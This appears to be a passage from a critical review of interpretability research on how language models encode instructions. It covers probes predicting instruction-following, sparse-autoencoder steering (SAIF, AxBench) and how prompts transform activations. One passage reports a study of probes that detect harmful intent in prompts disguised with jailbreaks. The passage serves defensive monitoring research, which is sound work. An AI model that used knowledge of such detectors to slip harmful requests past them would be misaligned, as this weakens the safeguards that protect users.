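Rocchetti and Ferrara also tracked the probes' accuracy across the prompt and reply. It stayed at chance throughout the prompt, rose sharply when the reply began, levelled off, and was highest at the token that ends the reply. They conclude that models monitor whether they are satisfying the request as they write, and do not plan in advance to satisfy it.

The appendix to Rocchetti and Ferrara's paper undermines this conclusion. The replies were a fixed collection, written by four language models or taken from existing texts such as news articles and product reviews. They ran each prompt and reply through the model under study in a single pass. To make wrong examples, they attached a correct reply for one version of a request to another version, so a 20-word sentence became a wrong answer to a request for five words.

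In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations for "Write a sentence of five words" are therefore identical whether the next thing in the file is a five-word sentence or a 20-word one. If h is the activation at the end of the prompt and each prompt has equally many right and wrong replies, then

P(the reply fits | h) = 1/2

No probe can do better than chance during the prompt, even if the model would have planned its own reply carefully. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves a general version of this for planning experiments: a decoder that receives the same input in two equally likely cases with different correct answers must be wrong at least half the time. The design therefore guaranteed chance accuracy during the prompt, so this result is not evidence about whether models plan.

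The later rise has a similar explanation. As soon as the reply begins, its words provide information about whether it fits the request. The opening of a football report shows that it is not the business news the prompt requested, but a reader can confirm an exact word count only at the end. The results show that a model's activations carry information about whether a text fits a request. However, the model was reading these replies, most of which it had not written. Monitoring would mean that the model uses this information to correct a reply in progress, and testing for that would require observing the model as it writes.

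#### Evidence from models' own replies

In Heo and colleagues' experiments, each model generated its own replies by always choosing the most probable token, so the prompt fully determined the reply. The design could therefore have detected planning. Their scores may reflect only the type of instruction, but other experiments with models' own replies found information about the reply in the activations at the end of the prompt.

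Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in exactly three bullet points or in JSON with given fields. They used a probe to predict whether the reply would keep to the format, and let it abstain when unsure. The JSON format was harder to predict. The probe's predictions for JSON were right at least 84% of the time, but it made them for only a small share of the questions in at least one dataset and for none in another. How good 84% is depends on how often the model broke the format, so Agarwal's comparison would be useful here too.

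In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unequal rates in one test. They had models write stories about an animal and used probes to predict, before the first word, which of four animals would appear. The four were equally common in the data, and the probes did better than chance, but the prompt may have contained hints about the animal that a person could have noticed by reading it.

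Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared probes of a model's activations before its reply with a classifier that received only the words of the prompt. In predicting whether a small Qwen model would solve mathematics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the classifier 0.64. The activations can therefore contain information about the model's success that is harder to get from the prompt's words. It is reasonable to expect something similar for instructions, although mathematics problems differ from requests to avoid a word.

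None of this shows that the model has planned its reply. Models often fail when a banned word is central to the task, as in the request for a joke about programmers that contains neither "joke" nor "programmers". A probe could therefore predict failure from activations that merely represent how closely the banned words relate to the topic, without the model having decided anything about its reply. Probes can support only the first of three easily confused claims that Sion separates: that activations contain information about a future reply, that the model constructed this information by working through possible replies, and that it uses the information to choose what to write.

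However, models do represent a task before they reply. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by the adjective. They copied activations from the end of the instruction into a prompt that contained only the adjective and a filler token, and the correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. So the model had represented the task before it received the adjective. This representation is specific to one task, and it can be present whether or not the model then performs the task well. The activations for different tasks formed separate clusters, so the result doesn't support a common signal for obeying instructions.

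### What the probes could have missed

Both studies support the conclusion that nobody has yet found a general signal for obeying instructions. Signals that work for one kind of request mostly fail on others. Zeng's probes for conflicts of role and of social rank fit this pattern because they are nearly perpendicular to each other.

Researchers disagree about how strongly these results support the claim that models have no such signal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. Sion argues more cautiously that a failed probe is evidence only against what that probe could have detected in the cases tested. Sion's position fits this evidence better, because the two studies used only linear probes on small models and read single activation vectors.

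Heo and colleagues' results show how easily such a probe can miss information. Their probe's AUROC on new tasks fell to between 0.54 and 0.58 halfway through the reply, then rose to between 0.72 and 0.86 at the end. At the halfway point, the model can still attend to the whole prompt and to half of the reply, so it has more information about success than at the beginning. The probe failed because that information was not readable along one direction in that token's vector. Dong and colleagues found a similar dip and interpreted it as a phase in which the model plans less and concentrates on the next words. But they applied probes trained at the end of the prompt to tokens in the middle of the reply, where the same information may be stored differently.

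A nonlinear probe sometimes detects more than a linear one. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b reason at length about mathematics, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network reached 0.76. But the network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the share of correct attempts on another set of problems. A more flexible probe is therefore not always more sensitive, and it can also learn more shortcuts.

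Both studies compared successes with failures, and a probe trained to separate the two would not detect a signal that is equally strong in both. A signal for "do what the user asks" could be like this, because a model tuned to follow instructions may attempt every instruction it receives, including those it fails because it loses count or can't avoid an obvious word. To look for such a signal, one could train a probe on pairs of prompts, one where the user gives the instruction "Answer in French" and one where a character says it in a story the model has to summarise. If this probe also worked on instructions of a different type, it would come closer to the concept of obeying than one trained on whether the reply turned out well.

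## Sparse autoencoder features as the concepts of an instruction

Unlike a linear probe, which finds only what a researcher has labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. He et al. searched these features for the concepts in an instruction. Their framework, SAIF, selects the features that become active when a prompt contains the instruction, then adds them to the model's activations on prompts without it. They conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts. But their results also fit a simpler account, in which the features mostly make certain words more likely.

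### From 65,000 features to fifteen

He and colleagues studied five instructions: three to translate a sentence (into French, English or Chinese), one to summarise a text, and one to include a keyword such as "Sunday". The texts came from a dataset of sentences in 15 languages. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders. The one for Gemma 2 2B has about 65,000 features per layer.

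They wrote each instruction in six ways. For French, three versions were in English ("Translate the sentence to French", "Provide a French translation of the given text" and "Convert this sentence to French") and the others were in Chinese, German and Japanese. They varied the wording because, they say, a difference-in-means vector built from one wording barely works for another. They cite an appendix for this claim, but it contains only examples of steered outputs and no comparison between wordings.

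For each instruction they made 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without. They then scored every feature j by

Δh_ij = 1(h_ij^with > 0) − 1(h_ij^without > 0)

C_j = (1/N) Σ_i 1(Δh_ij > 0)

where h_ij is the activity of feature j on pair i, N is the number of pairs, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. C_j is therefore the share of pairs in which the instruction switches the feature on.

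A hypothetical feature might be active only with the instruction in 600 of the 800 pairs, in both prompts in 100, in neither in 80, and only without the instruction in 20. Its score would be 600/800 = 0.75. The 100 pairs in which it is active in both prompts would not raise its score, even if the instruction made the feature ten times as active.

The score also doesn't measure whether a feature responds across all six wordings, which is what they were meant to test. If the wordings are equally common, a feature that responds to all the English versions and none of the others scores 0.5, and so does a feature that responds to half of the pairs in every version. The two would rank equally, although only the second could represent a concept that survives rewording. Ranking each feature by its lowest score on any single wording would have separated them.

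The 15 highest-scoring features become the steering vector:

z_new = z + Σ α_i v_i, where α_i = μ_i + β s_i

Here z is the residual stream at the last token, v_i is the direction of feature i, μ_i is the feature's average activity on prompts with the instruction, and s_i is the standard deviation of that activity. He et al. set β to 0, which adds each feature at its usual strength. Steering kept working for β between −1 and 1 in the Gemma models, but only between −0.1 and 0.1 in Llama. They suggest that Llama has stricter boundaries between features. A simpler explanation is that feature activity varied more relative to its average in Llama, so the same β changed the strength by a larger proportion.

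The directions and strengths are the same for every prompt, so the 15 terms add up to one fixed vector. SAIF therefore steers in much the same way as Stolfo and colleagues did, although He and colleagues criticised that work for controlling the model without explaining it. SAIF also breaks the vector into named parts, but this explains more only if the names are right and the parts do what their names imply.

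### How well the features steer

GPT-4o mini graded each steered output five times, and the majority grade counted. Grade A meant that the output followed the instruction completely, B that it contained "instruction keywords" but didn't follow the instruction completely, and C that it was irrelevant. Strict accuracy is the share of As, and loose accuracy is the share of As and Bs. These measures differ from IFEval's strict and loose scores, which both require the output to satisfy the instruction.

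For French translation with Gemma 2 2B, He et al. tried the top-ranked feature and another that is active on texts about translation, and each alone gave an accuracy of zero. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to five features, rose noticeably at around ten, and peaked at 15, where strict accuracy was about 0.25 and loose accuracy about 0.7. It fell beyond 15, which they attribute to noise from the additional features.

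The paper summarises its results as "over 30% strict accuracy" across tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the French results for Gemma 2 2B, where strict accuracy was about 0.25 in the experiment on the number of features and 0.23 in another. Llama reached about 0.3. The paper also describes loose accuracy as only slightly below that of the written instruction, but in the experiment where strict accuracy was 0.23, loose accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the written instruction.

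Loose accuracy also overstates how well the method works. In that experiment, Bs made up 41% of all outputs and almost two thirds of the loose successes. To give a B, the grader only had to find keywords from the instruction, and a vector that makes the model write "French" and "translation" will produce those keywords whether or not the model understands the instruction. The paper's main text nevertheless describes a B as a case where the model understands the instruction but doesn't fully carry it out.

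The paper's own examples look very much like this. Given a Greek sentence about a Spanish province, the steered model began "The French translation government, it is a part of the Spanish" and continued in English about the Balearic Islands. Given an English sentence about a divorce, it wrote "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French" and followed this with a complaint about the format. Both count as loose successes. In an output that counts as a failure, the model only repeated the word "Translation".

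Even the main example of strict success is doubtful. The Chinese source says that something seems simple, that a woman's soup isn't as clear as Robi's, and that it is inedible. The steered model wrote "Elle a une soupe simple, mais son goût hésite" ("She has a simple soup, but its taste hesitates") and added that it is not as clear as Robi. The output is in French and about the right soup, but it invents the hesitating taste and omits that the soup is inedible. The grader seems to have judged the language of the output more carefully than the translation.

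Keyword inclusion has the opposite problem. The output "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information" counts as only a loose success, although it contains the required word and would pass a check like those in IFEval.

### Several concepts or one concept in pieces

He et al. infer from the failure of single features that an instruction "cannot be adequately represented by a single concept". Their conclusion is plausible on other grounds, since a request for a French translation specifies both an operation and a language. One selected feature promotes "translation" and "translators", another "French" and "France", and a third "language" and "languages". But the experiment on the number of features doesn't show that the model needs all of these concepts.

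One reason is that adding more features also makes the steering vector longer. If 15 features are perpendicular and equally strong, their sum is √15 (about 3.9) times as long as one of them. A single feature at its usual strength may be too weak, and the paper doesn't report trying one at 3.9 times that strength.

There is some evidence that a single strong feature can be enough to change the language a model writes in. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) held single features of Gemma 2 9B at high fixed values while the model wrote. They report several cases in which a country's feature made the model use that country's language. When they asked for an example of a code block and held a "spain" feature high, the model wrote a comment in the code in Spanish, though this is much easier than translating a sentence.

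Another reason for doubt is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder divides one concept among several features, as larger autoencoders tend to do more. Suppose the model represents French along the direction (1, 0). A small autoencoder might learn this direction, while a larger one might learn (0.8, 0.6) for French in requests and (0.8, −0.6) for French in news reports. Adding both gives (1.6, 0), which is purely French. Adding only one pushes the model toward French but also by 0.6 along an unrelated direction. If steering works only with both, a researcher who counts features would conclude that French consists of two concepts, although the model has one.

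He and colleagues mention splitting as another reason steering needs many features, but they don't consider how it affects their conclusion. How many features steering needs depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. They found that an autoencoder with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B yielded almost nothing interpretable under their settings, while one with 65,000 worked well. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The figure of 15 is therefore not a count of the concepts in "Translate the sentence to French".

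Correlations between the features also don't show whether they are distinct concepts or fragments of one. The activity of the top 20 features was more strongly correlated when the instruction came after the text than when it came before. He and colleagues take this as support for their view that following an instruction requires several features to work together, but fragments of one concept would also be active together.

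Swapping one feature for another would be more informative. SAIF also selected features for translation into Chinese, so one could take the French vector and replace only the feature that promotes "French" with the corresponding one for Chinese, keeping the translation features unchanged. If the features are separate concepts that the model combines, the output should be a Chinese translation. If they are fragments or vocabulary, the output would probably mix languages.

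### What the fifteen features respond to

The selected features are a strange collection. He and colleagues list the words associated with six of them, and give texts that activate the others. The six are:

| Words | Rank | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| translation, Translation, translators | near the top | translation |
| French, France, french | 2 | the word "French" and related names |
| language, Speaking, languages | 3 | language in general |
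| bienfaits, attentes, prochaines | 13 | text in French |
| here, Here, Below | 14 | introducing something |
| NameInMap, CloseOperation, Jspwriter | 15 | names from program code |

They present these words as texts that activate the features. But another of their lists gives the same words for the second-ranked feature, number 33659, as the ones whose probability the feature raises most, so the table probably shows effects on the output. This matters because a feature can promote the word "French" without making a model write in French. Of the six, only the one ranked 13th promotes ordinary French words. Removing that feature and keeping the other 14 would be an easy way to test whether the French in the successful outputs comes mainly from it.

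He et al. say the features ranked 14th and 15th seem irrelevant. They may be wrong about the one that promotes "Here" and "Below". A chat model often begins its reply to a translation request with "Here is the translation", so this feature could reflect how the model is about to begin. It is harder to argue that the feature promoting code names is relevant.

The activating texts for the remaining features suggest that using six wordings didn't remove the effect of wording. Several are about sentences, such as one that mentions the inability to "utter complete sentences" and another that compares two sentences. One asks how to convert text into hyperlinks. "Sentence" and "convert" are words from the English versions of the instruction. Other texts are about the meaning of a name or phrase, which is at least related to translation.

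The comparison that produced C_j is likely to yield such features because, like the difference-in-means vectors of Stolfo and colleagues, it captures whatever the instruction adds to the prompt. Comparing requests for French with requests for Italian would have removed the features for "sentence", "translation" and "here", and left those for the language.

### Vocabulary in the last layer

SAIF worked best in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where loose accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.33 one layer earlier. In layers before those two, steering failed, and the model tended to repeat itself or write text unrelated to the instruction. He et al. conclude that the last layer plays a critical role in following instructions.

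But a vector added in the last layer, as in Heo and colleagues' intervention, can only change the scores of the possible next tokens. Ignoring a rescaling step, the score of token w is z·u_w, where u_w is the direction for that token. Adding a steering vector v gives

(z + v)·u_w = z·u_w + v·u_w

so every token receives a fixed bonus, v·u_w, whatever the prompt is about. If the bonus for "French" is 3, its odds against a token with no bonus rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. No later layer remains that could use v to look up the source sentence, find its meaning or choose a matching word.

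The model can still produce a translation, because each word it produces becomes part of its input. Once the bonus has made it begin with a French word, it processes that word and the source text through all its layers, and it may then continue in French about the same subject. On this account, the features bias the vocabulary and the model's ordinary processing does the translating. One could test this by adding the same bonuses directly to the token scores without changing the activations. For features in the last layer, the result should be almost identical, even though a list of bonuses is not the concept of translating into French.

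He and colleagues also traced features for French back through the layers. In the last layer, the relevant feature promotes "French" and "Paris" and ranks second. It ranks eighth one layer before the last and 15th two layers before. Three layers before the last, the closest feature promotes the names of several languages, including English, Spanish and Hindi. Four layers before, the closest feature promotes "Belgian" and "Brussels". They interpret this as a progression between language-specific and more general representations.

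Their method would show much the same pattern even if the model represented French equally well throughout its layers. They recognised a feature by the words it promotes, and this direct effect is a good guide to a feature's role only near the output. An earlier feature can matter because of how later layers use it. Dumas and colleagues, for example, found that the language of the answer entered the residual stream around the middle layers. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also found that steering worked best in middle layers, though it changed sparse features of the queries that attention uses to select information, rather than the residual stream.

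The position of the instruction may have influenced the features in a similarly superficial way. Steering reached a strict accuracy of 0.23 when the instruction came after the text and 0.14 when it came before. Feature 33659 and most of the others also activated more reliably when the instruction came after. If the researchers read the features at the last token, as they do when steering, that token is part of the request when the instruction comes last, but part of an unrelated sentence when the instruction comes first. Words like "French" are probably easier to detect in the request.

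The paper, including its appendices, has no control with random features. The most useful control would add 15 random features from the same layer at the same strengths, to show how often an instruction-tuned model translates or summarises after any disturbance. A model given a sentence without a task may well summarise or explain it even without added features. The paper also has no control with prompts that only mention France, and no test that removes the features when the prompt asks for French.

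### AxBench and the simple baselines

The doubts about SAIF are part of a broader dispute about sparse autoencoders. In January 2025, a month before SAIF appeared, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) presented a large comparison of ways to detect and steer concepts. The researchers took 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the researchers trained the competing methods on 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

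In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary request while a method pushes it towards a concept, for instance the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for how well the reply includes the concept (c), how well it answers the request (r), and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

which is 1.5 for scores of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any of the three is zero. This prevents a method from winning by making the model repeat "bridge" forever. The table shows average results over two layers in each model. Detection scores are AUROCs.

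| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect a concept and steer the model towards it. Autoencoder features did worse than the simple difference in means at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose the feature greatly improved detection but not steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer.

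The loss to prompting is less damaging than it looks, because a method could reveal part of how the model follows instructions and still be a poor way to control it. Prompting works because the developers trained the model to follow written requests, which is the ability that SAIF tries to explain. The loss to difference in means is more serious, because He and colleagues present autoencoder features as a remedy for the weaknesses of difference-in-means vectors but report no measured comparison between the two.

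They could fairly object that *AxBench* steers with one feature at a time, which they also found ineffective, and that including a topic in a reply is simpler than translating. But the results don't support their emphasis on the last layer, since autoencoder features and difference-in-means vectors both steered worse at the later of the two layers in each model. At the later layers, stronger steering also kept putting more of the concept into the reply while the reply answered the request less and less, as one would expect if late steering inserts words.

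Poor labels explain some of the low scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore labelled features using posts from the Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. On several forums, single features labelled this way steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

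This partly restores the case for the features. Jørgensen and Hansen found that choosing features only by how well their activity matched a tag worked nearly as well as also checking whether they promoted suitable words, so a feature that detects a topic often helps to produce it. But they tested the 50 best matches for each forum, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts at random, so their results don't show what a typical feature does. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same published autoencoders that He and colleagues had used on it with apparent success.

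Their steered outputs show the drawbacks of this control. When a user asked for sights in Montgomery, Alabama, a "China" feature made the model write a guide to Beijing instead. When a user asked how to say "good evening" in French, an "alcohol" feature left the correct answer intact and added a warning to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage". The "China" feature displaced the user's task, whereas the "alcohol" feature came close to what one would want from a concept that the model can combine with a task.

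### Harmful intent and missing information

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, but in 2025 it published results that led it to give them lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes using sparse autoencoder features could detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless, for example by asking only for the number of words in the request. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data.

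Ordinary linear probes on the activations were almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe using only one autoencoder feature failed to fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

To test whether the probes generalised worse because they used too few features, Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. These also generalised worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The same could happen with instructions. If part of what represents "translate into French" lies in the reconstruction error, SAIF can't select it, because it ranks only features.

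Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found no advantage for autoencoder probes over simpler ones on 113 classification tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that autoencoders recover a model's true set of concepts, if there is such a set. One flaw they mention is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for French could be inactive on "Translate this to French" because a narrower feature for requests to translate into French is active. A researcher who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the request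 didn't activate the concept of French.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a rule based on a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one based on many small cues. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one means either that the autoencoder failed to find the right concept or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts.

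Another participant in the discussion with Marks pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the researcher's, in which case a feature that captured the model's concept exactly would do worse on the researcher's labels. A fairer test would be whether the feature predicts what the model does, such as whether it refuses. In their work on French, He and colleagues could have tested this. With the written instruction at the end of the prompt, most of their features were active in more than 80% of cases, and the model scored 0.75. If the features are the concepts the model uses, they should have been weaker in the prompts where it failed.

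### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these negative results with the successes of sparse autoencoders, by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In *AxBench*, the researcher first names a concept, then tries to detect it or steer towards it. Other methods are good at this, since a probe can use all the information in the activations, while an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of it. But researchers can't use a probe to find out which concept they should have looked for.

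Their main example of discovery uses news headlines. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that predict how many readers engage with them, and have a language model describe those features. The descriptions become hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model directly. Peng and colleagues also cite work that traced a model's steps as it wrote a rhyming couplet and found a feature for "rabbit" active before the model began the line ending with that word.

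An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it to discover hypotheses, because they can test a hypothesis without the feature. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines directly and check whether those about protests attract more readers. Peng and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders are useless for known concepts, and the results of Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the division between discovering concepts and working with known ones isn't sharp.

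In SAIF, ranking 65,000 features by C_j is a form of discovery, because nobody specified "language" or "here" in advance. Adding the features to make the model write French is an attempt to act on a known concept. On this view, SAIF's most valuable product is its odd list of features rather than the steering vector. The list suggests, for instance, that a request for a translation already prepares the model to begin with "Here". A researcher could test this by counting how often the model's replies to such requests begin that way, and by checking whether the feature is also active for requests that the model answers without that opening.

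Several projects in 2026 have continued the search for useful features, mostly for control. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds a steering direction from the top features in a way that resembles SAIF, but it scores a feature by

Δ_i = average activity on texts that show the behaviour − average activity on neutral texts

This uses how strongly a feature activates, not only whether it is active. It also measures something else, because a text in French and a request for French may activate different features. *LangFIR* (2026) likewise looks for the features of particular languages in text written in those languages, and uses them to steer the language of the output. Such features could help explain how the choice of a language leads to words in that language, but not how the request leads to that choice. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses autoencoder features to make instruction tuning work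 with less data.

The autoencoders may also have been unsuitable for studying instructions. According to Wu et al., none was available for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B in early 2025, and researchers commonly used the one for the base model. He et al. presumably did the same, which would mean they looked for the concepts of an instruction among features learned from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

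*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes this obstacle for the Qwen3 family by training autoencoders on the instruction-tuned models. The autoencoders cover the residual stream and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network in each layer. The paper's only steering experiments so far are on refusal, which is a poor stand-in for instructions about language or format because even random vectors suppressed it in experiments by Guardieiro and colleagues.

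## How changing the instruction changes the activations

Steering vectors and autoencoder features both treat a concept as a direction in activation space. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write an activation h as

h = Σ β_c r_c + ε

where r_c is the direction of concept c (with length one), β_c is the amount of that concept in the activation, and ε is whatever remains. If the hypothesis is right, an instruction could change this sum in at least two ways. It could add the same amount of one concept to every activation, as a steering vector does. Or it could multiply amounts that are already there, so that a story's emotion counts for more and its topic for less.

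Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied what kind of change an instruction makes to a model's activations. They gave models the same texts or images under two prompts and asked how complicated a function has to be to turn the activations from one prompt into those from the other.

### Regrouping stories by emotion

One of their datasets contains 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics. A model processes every story twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" Cheng and Kriegeskorte record the activation at the last token of the prompt in each layer. They then fit one function that should turn any story's topic activation x into its emotion activation. They use five classes of function:

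| Class | Formula | What it does to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | moves them all by the same vector |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | also turns or mirrors the whole set, and enlarges or shrinks it by one factor |
| Scaling by axis | b + (x − a)QD | also stretches each coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | can stretch them along any direction and mix coordinates |
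| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | can bend the set, using a small neural network g |

In these formulas, a and b are vectors, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix, and M is any matrix. Each class includes the one before it, so it should fit at least as well on the data used for fitting.

An invented example with four stories and two numbers per activation shows how the classes differ.

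| Story | Topic prompt | Emotion prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sad, about a career | (0, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Joyful, about a career | (0, 1) | (6, 7) |
| Sad, about a family | (4, 0) | (7, 3) |
| Joyful, about a family | (4, 1) | (7, 7) |

Under the topic prompt, the two career stories are 1 apart and the two sad stories are 4 apart. Under the emotion prompt, the two distances swap, so the stories group by emotion.

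The best shift adds the average difference, (4.5, 4.5). It moves the two career stories to (4.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), which are still 1 apart. No other vector would do better, because adding the same vector to two points never changes the distance between them. Rotation also preserves distances, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so the career stories would still be closer together than the sad ones. Dividing the first number by 4, multiplying the second by 4, and then adding (6, 3) works, and this transformation belongs to the third class, scaling by axis.

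Stretching the coordinates works only because topic and emotion each have their own coordinate, which is rare in real models. If topic lay along (1, 1) and emotion along (1, −1), stretching the two coordinates would change distances along both directions by the same factor, and only an affine function could turn the first set of activations into the second exactly. The change in concepts would still be just as simple, with four times as much emotion and a quarter as much topic.

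### How much of the change each class explains

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit each function on four fifths of the texts or images and test it on the rest. If RSS_0 is the total squared distance between the two sets of activations, and RSS_k is what remains after applying class k, then

R²_k = (RSS_0 − RSS_k) / RSS_0

is the share of the change that class k explains. The incremental share is R²_k minus the share for the class before it. In the example with four stories, RSS_0 is 45 + 72 + 18 + 45 = 180, and 18 remains after the shift. The shift therefore explains 90% of the change. Rotation with uniform scaling adds 2.6 percentage points, and scaling by axis adds the last 7.4. These figures suggest that the shift is nearly all that the instruction does, but the regrouping comes entirely from the last 7.4 points.

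The experiments covered three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B) and three models that also process images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B). Each group was tested on three datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 texts or images each. Changing the prompt hardly changed the activations in early layers, where the squared distance between activations under different prompts was 0.01% to 1% of their squared length. This percentage grew with depth and reached 10% to 100% near the final layer.

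Shifts explained the largest share of this change, especially in early layers. The affine class added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling by axis and the nonlinear class added least. The paper shows these shares only in graphs. The order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs whose first question was unrelated to the text, such as "What is the capital of France?"

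Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that mixing between dimensions may be a key part of how prompts reorganise activations. But in the version of the example with diagonal directions, an affine function mixes coordinates even when it only increases one concept and reduces another. The advantage of affine functions over scaling each axis separately may therefore only show that concepts don't line up with coordinates.

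In early layers, shifts explained less of the change in OPT than in Llama and Qwen, and rotation explained more. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama and Qwen may use a compact code for instructions, while OPT spreads the effect of a prompt over more dimensions. However, OPT was the only one of the three models without instruction tuning, and its prompts had a different format, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

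### Distances and answers

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether real activations regroup as in the example. They compared the distances between activations with the distances expected if the model sorted its inputs by the requested property. They also computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when items with the same label lie close together and far from the rest. In the four-story example, the silhouette score for emotion rises from −0.36 under the topic prompt to 0.75 under the emotion prompt. Activations in the real models also lay closer to the requested grouping, most clearly in the top layers.

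This grouping may reflect the answers more than the instruction. The activation at the last token of the prompt determines the first word of the reply, so a model about to answer "joy" for some stories and "sadness" for others must have different activations for them by the last layer, however it arrived at the answers. One could control for this by assigning a letter to each emotion, with a different assignment for every story, and asking for the letter. Two joyful stories would then need different answers, and any remaining grouping by emotion would be better evidence of the instruction's effect.

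Part of the result about distances is also true by construction. The paper doesn't name its distance measure, but it states that the first two classes (shifts, and rotations with uniform scaling) leave the ranking of distances and the silhouette scores unchanged. That is true of Euclidean distance, but a shift can change cosine distance. If the measure was Euclidean, no experiment was needed to show that these two classes can't regroup the activations. The informative comparison is among the other three classes. Affine functions came much closer to the target grouping than scaling by axis did, and nonlinear functions came closest, by a smaller margin.

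The researchers then ran a causal test. They ran a model on the first prompt, replaced the last token's activation in one layer with the output of a fitted function, and let the model continue. As a reference, they inserted the real activation from the second prompt. Shifts alone made the answers fit the second prompt better, and each further class of functions brought them closer to the reference.

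The paper gives sample answers for a pair of prompts, the first about whether there are people in a photograph and the second about how many there are. The table shows how many answers matched those obtained with the real activation.

| Function | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | 6 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Scaling by axis | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
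| Affine | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Nonlinear | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |

These samples are too few to compare the models. But in LLaVA, rotation with uniform scaling (second row) produced the right kind of answer almost every time, even though it can't regroup activations. Later layers respond to an activation's position as well as its distance from other activations, so a model can change its answer without the regrouping that the paper emphasises.

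When the first prompt was "What is the capital of France?", LLaVA normally answered "Paris". After a shift, which adds a vector to the activation, it answered "two" for almost every photograph. The vector apparently carried both the request for a number and a typical number. Rotation with uniform scaling and the affine function each gave the reference answer for five of seven photographs, and the nonlinear function did so for six. The activation therefore contained information about the number of people in the photograph, even though the question was about France.

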